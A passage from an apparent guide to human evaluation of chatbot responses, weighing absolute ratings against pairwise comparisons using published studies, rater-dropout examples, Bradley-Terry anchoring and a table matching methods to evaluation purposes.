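Rating harm can expose people to hours of unpleasant material. Aroyo and colleagues report a median time of 120 seconds per conversation, so rating all 350 at that pace would take nearly 12 hours. They warned participants that the conversations might contain offensive content and let them quit at any time. The *PluriHarms* study took participants a median of 65 minutes and gave them a two-minute break before the rating began.

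Neither study measured how distress affected the ratings, but dropout could plausibly bias them. If people with more experience of online abuse, who tend to give higher harm ratings, are also more likely to quit, the remaining ratings will make the chatbot look safer. Suppose the 20 raters most affected by the material, out of a panel of 100, would give a response an average of 4 for harmfulness and the other 80 an average of 3. If half of the 20 leave, the mean falls only from 3.20 to 3.11.

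Distress could also change how raters work. Some may skim a graphic description to avoid its details, and a speed check could then remove them as careless. Others may get used to the material and rate later items as less harmful. A developer can test for this by placing items of similar severity early and late in the session, in a different order for each rater.

Shorter sessions and an option to skip items would reduce raters' exposure to harmful content. The developer should record a skipped item as missing, because treating it as harmless would lower the harmfulness scores of the responses that people found hardest to read. The report should state how many raters quit, when, and how they had rated items before quitting.

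## Rating one answer compared with choosing between two

A choice between two responses puts them in order but leaves open whether either is any good. Suppose a developer tests two pairs of responses to the question about the father's driving:

| | Comparison | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 80% choose A over B | A averages 1.6 and B 1.2 |
| Pair 2 | 80% choose C over D | C averages 4.7 and D 4.3 |

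The comparisons look the same for both pairs. Only the ratings show that A and B are both bad and C and D are both good, and the gap between the pairs' ratings is too wide for range-equalizing bias to explain. A developer deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough to release therefore needs absolute ratings. To find out which of two versions is better, the developer can use either method, and the better method is the one that gives the more trustworthy answer for the same effort.

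### How much information a choice contains

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave crowd workers seven tasks, none involving chatbots. Each task had 100 workers, who either gave every item a number or picked the higher of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors.

In all seven tasks, the people who compared made fewer errors and finished sooner. When they judged distances between cities, 17% of their choices were wrong, against 46% of the choices derived from numbers. The gap was much smaller in the two tasks that were matters of opinion, where an error meant a disagreement between workers. The error rates were 29% against 31% for advertising taglines, and 22% against 27% for image search results. Judging helpfulness is more like judging a tagline than estimating a distance. *Measuring Scalar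 Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which comparing political texts and similar material gave more robust rankings than rating them directly.

Choosing between two responses also discards information about how much better one is. Suppose a rater privately scores both responses and reports only which scored higher. If the scoring errors follow a bell curve and the responses are nearly equal, the developer needs π/2 (about 1.57) times as many pairs to estimate the gap as they would with the scores themselves. Comparisons need fewer pairs only if seeing the responses together reduces the typical error in the difference by more than a fifth. Shah and colleagues likewise conclude that comparisons are better when their noise is low enough, and they advise measuring the noise of both methods on a small sample first.

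### The same experts using both methods

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested both methods on Chinese paintings. They recruited 15 specialists, five for each of three kinds of painting. Each group scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition. After a two-day break, the same people compared 612 pairs of those paintings.

| | Comparisons | Ratings |
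|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts' rankings (Kendall's W, from 0 to 1) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Agreement on single pairs (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Each expert's correlation with the group's ranking | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Total time | 108 hours | 7 hours |

The experts agreed more, and more evenly, when comparing paintings than when rating them, but comparing also took far more work. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per quality but received only one rating from each expert, so the comparison rankings averaged out many more mistakes. Kappa is a fairer measure because it is calculated from individual pairs, with the higher-rated painting counted as the expert's choice. The gap in kappa is smaller but still favours comparisons.

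Ratings look better when expert time is limited. A ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the whole group's comparison-based ranking. A ranking from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the whole group's rating-based ranking and took about a fifth of the time.

The experts used the rating scale very differently. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. The three groups saw different paintings, which may explain part of this variation. Every expert could consult reference paintings for each score throughout the session, but this did not produce a common scale. Comparisons remove the effect of a rater's strictness, but the experts still differed in how often they called ties. Some never did, while one called a tie for about a quarter of the pairs.

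### Tests on chatbot responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) report a much worse match between the two methods in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected judgments of 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen crowd workers scored single responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better response or called the pair equal.

The ratings and the choices agreed on 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance. They produced opposite winners on 14.2%. On the remaining 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner.

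Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflict to the methods, but different people gave the ratings and made the choices. They found that one person's choice matched the majority of three others using the same method 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two was a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and choices would match about 63% of the time. The method may still have had some effect, because that comparison is between two panels of three, which should agree more often than one person and a panel. But most of the conflict could be ordinary disagreement between people.

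The choice of method may also affect which chatbot looks better. Bansal and colleagues used AI feedback to make two improved versions of a model, one using choices and the other using ratings, and had people judge both against a reference model on 553 prompts. When people made choices, the version built with choices beat the reference model 45.1% of the time, and the version built with ratings beat it 39.2% of the time. When people gave ratings, the two versions' win rates were within a point of each other. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

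In another project, the same people used both methods. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published the choices that raters made between pairs of HelpSteer2 responses after scoring both. Raters had six options, ranging from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no tie. The average choice correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, no doubt partly because raters wanted to be consistent with the scores they had just given.

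When two responses had equal scores, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. This suggests that raters choosing between two responses can detect differences too small for a five-point scale. Some of this consistency is luck, since three people who choose "slightly better" at random will all pick the same side a quarter of the time. Before filtering, agreement was not clearly higher for the choices (weighted kappa 0.489) than for the first helpfulness ratings (0.465).

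*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* gives a reason not to expect one winner. The researchers compared a chatbot with three variants of itself, using five methods. They expected the main chatbot to win each time, so a higher win rate counted as greater sensitivity. These are the results for overall preference:

| Advantage of the main chatbot | Choice at each turn | Choice between conversations with people | Choice between conversations with itself | Single marks at each turn | Single rating at the end |
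|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Larger model | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Extra training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

Choosing at each turn worked best when one chatbot's replies often made no sense in context, which someone in the middle of a conversation notices at once. For the larger model, the single rating at the end worked slightly better. That rating is based on only about 68 conversations per chatbot, so the small differences in that row mean little, but the other two rows show large differences between methods. The single ratings also varied so much from day to day that the researchers had to test all four chatbots at the same time.

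### The case against comparisons

Seeing two responses together makes every difference more visible, including differences that shouldn't matter. The chatbot with longer replies won 73% to 85% of direct choices across three questions, but only 52% to 65% when people judged each chatbot alone. These win rates don't show whether the direct comparisons were more sensitive to a real difference in quality or exaggerated a bias toward longer replies.

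Comparisons also become unreliable when the responses are close in quality. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 overall but 0.78 when one system was clearly weaker. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study of chatbot comparisons in which people agreed on about 63% of pairs when ties counted and 81% when they didn't. Dropping ties removes many of the closest pairs, so the higher figure mostly reflects easy decisions.

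If raters can't declare a tie, a 50–50 split may mean that they have no preference or that each half of the panel strongly prefers a different answer. A tie option helps to separate these cases, although raters differ in how readily they use it.

People may also choose differently when they compare the same two answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers, one of which drew on personal information, to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their first choices.

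| First choice | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The researchers sensibly used only the strong preferences to test their model. The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, though, because there were so few pairs. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so 58.6% is further above chance than a comparison with a coin flip suggests. The participants didn't repeat any absolute ratings, so we can't tell from this result whether choices are less stable than scores. In Zhao and colleagues' study, experts made the same choice again 78% to 93% of the time, but they were judging paintings and repeated the comparisons within the same round of work.

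Choices can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen even if every rater is consistent. Suppose three people rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

In practice, cycles appear to be a smaller problem than disagreement between raters. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate students compared six answers to each of 50 questions in pairs, making 15 pairs per question. Different people saw each pair in the two possible orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models, and on 33.2% when they all came from one model.

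Feng and colleagues calculated that ranking the harder answers consistently would require changing at least 6.5 verdicts per question. About five of those changes (15 × 0.332) only resolve conflicting verdicts on the same pair, which leaves roughly 1.5 for cycles and other inconsistencies between pairs. For the easier answers, almost none are left. Zhao and colleagues likewise found cycles or similar contradictions in at most 4.5% of any expert's sets of three paintings.

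Comparisons also take a lot of time. Feng and colleagues' students needed 10.4 minutes for each harder pair. Comparing every item with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 responses. Licht and colleagues note that comparing only a sample of pairs reduces this number. A developer with only two chatbots needs one pair per prompt, or 100 pairs for 100 prompts.

### Combining the two

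A developer can use comparisons to find the order and a few absolute ratings to fix the level. Zhao and colleagues did this with their paintings, and the same calculation would work for responses:

1. Estimate each response's position, q, from the choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common tool for this, the chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B)). A response that wins 75% of the time is therefore about 1.1 units ahead.
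2. Choose a few anchor responses whose absolute ratings the raters agree on.
3. Use the anchors to fit a and b in the formula: score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b)). This keeps every score between 1 and 5.

Suppose the anchors are rated 2 and 4 and have positions of −1.5 and 1.5. Then a is about 0.73 and b is 0. A response at position 0.6 gets a score of 3.4, and one at 3.0 gets 4.6.

Zhao and colleagues used three to six anchors for each quality and kind of painting, and pulled the anchors towards their rated levels while estimating the positions. Two models of the choices then gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors. The scores therefore depend little on which model is used, but like any anchored scores, they depend heavily on the anchors' own ratings.

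Raters can also see both responses together and score each one, as in the HelpSteer2 and PRISM projects. This records how good the rater thinks each response is, and the rater's strictness cancels out when the two scores are compared. But these scores don't replace separate ratings. When Bansal and colleagues tried this method, the winners differed from those implied by separate ratings in 58% of pairs. If a developer wants both kinds of judgment, collecting the separate ratings first, as Zhao and colleagues did, prevents the comparisons from influencing them.

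A simpler addition is a button for rejecting both responses. Wang and colleagues offered "Neither response is valid" but excluded those votes from their final data. In a safety test, the developer should count them, because they identify pairs in which even the better response is unacceptable. If a rater doesn't press the button, though, that doesn't mean both responses are safe.

### Which method suits which purpose

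Comparisons are most useful when the developer already knows that both versions are acceptable and wants to detect a small improvement.

For training reward models, the evidence favours neither method. Wang and colleagues trained models on ratings and on choices for the same collection of responses. The best model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on a standard benchmark, and the best trained only on choices scored 92.7. Training first on ratings and then on choices raised the score to 93.7.

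| Purpose | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Decide whether responses are safe or good enough | Absolute ratings, with written descriptions of the scale points |
| Choose between two similar versions | Comparisons, with random left–right order and a tie option |
| Rank many responses and show how good they are | Comparisons of a sample of pairs, plus absolute ratings of a few anchors |
| Follow a chatbot over several years | Absolute ratings with the same anchors each time, or comparisons with saved responses |
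| Find out what is wrong with a response | Separate absolute ratings for each quality |
| Train a reward model | Either method, or both if the budget allows |
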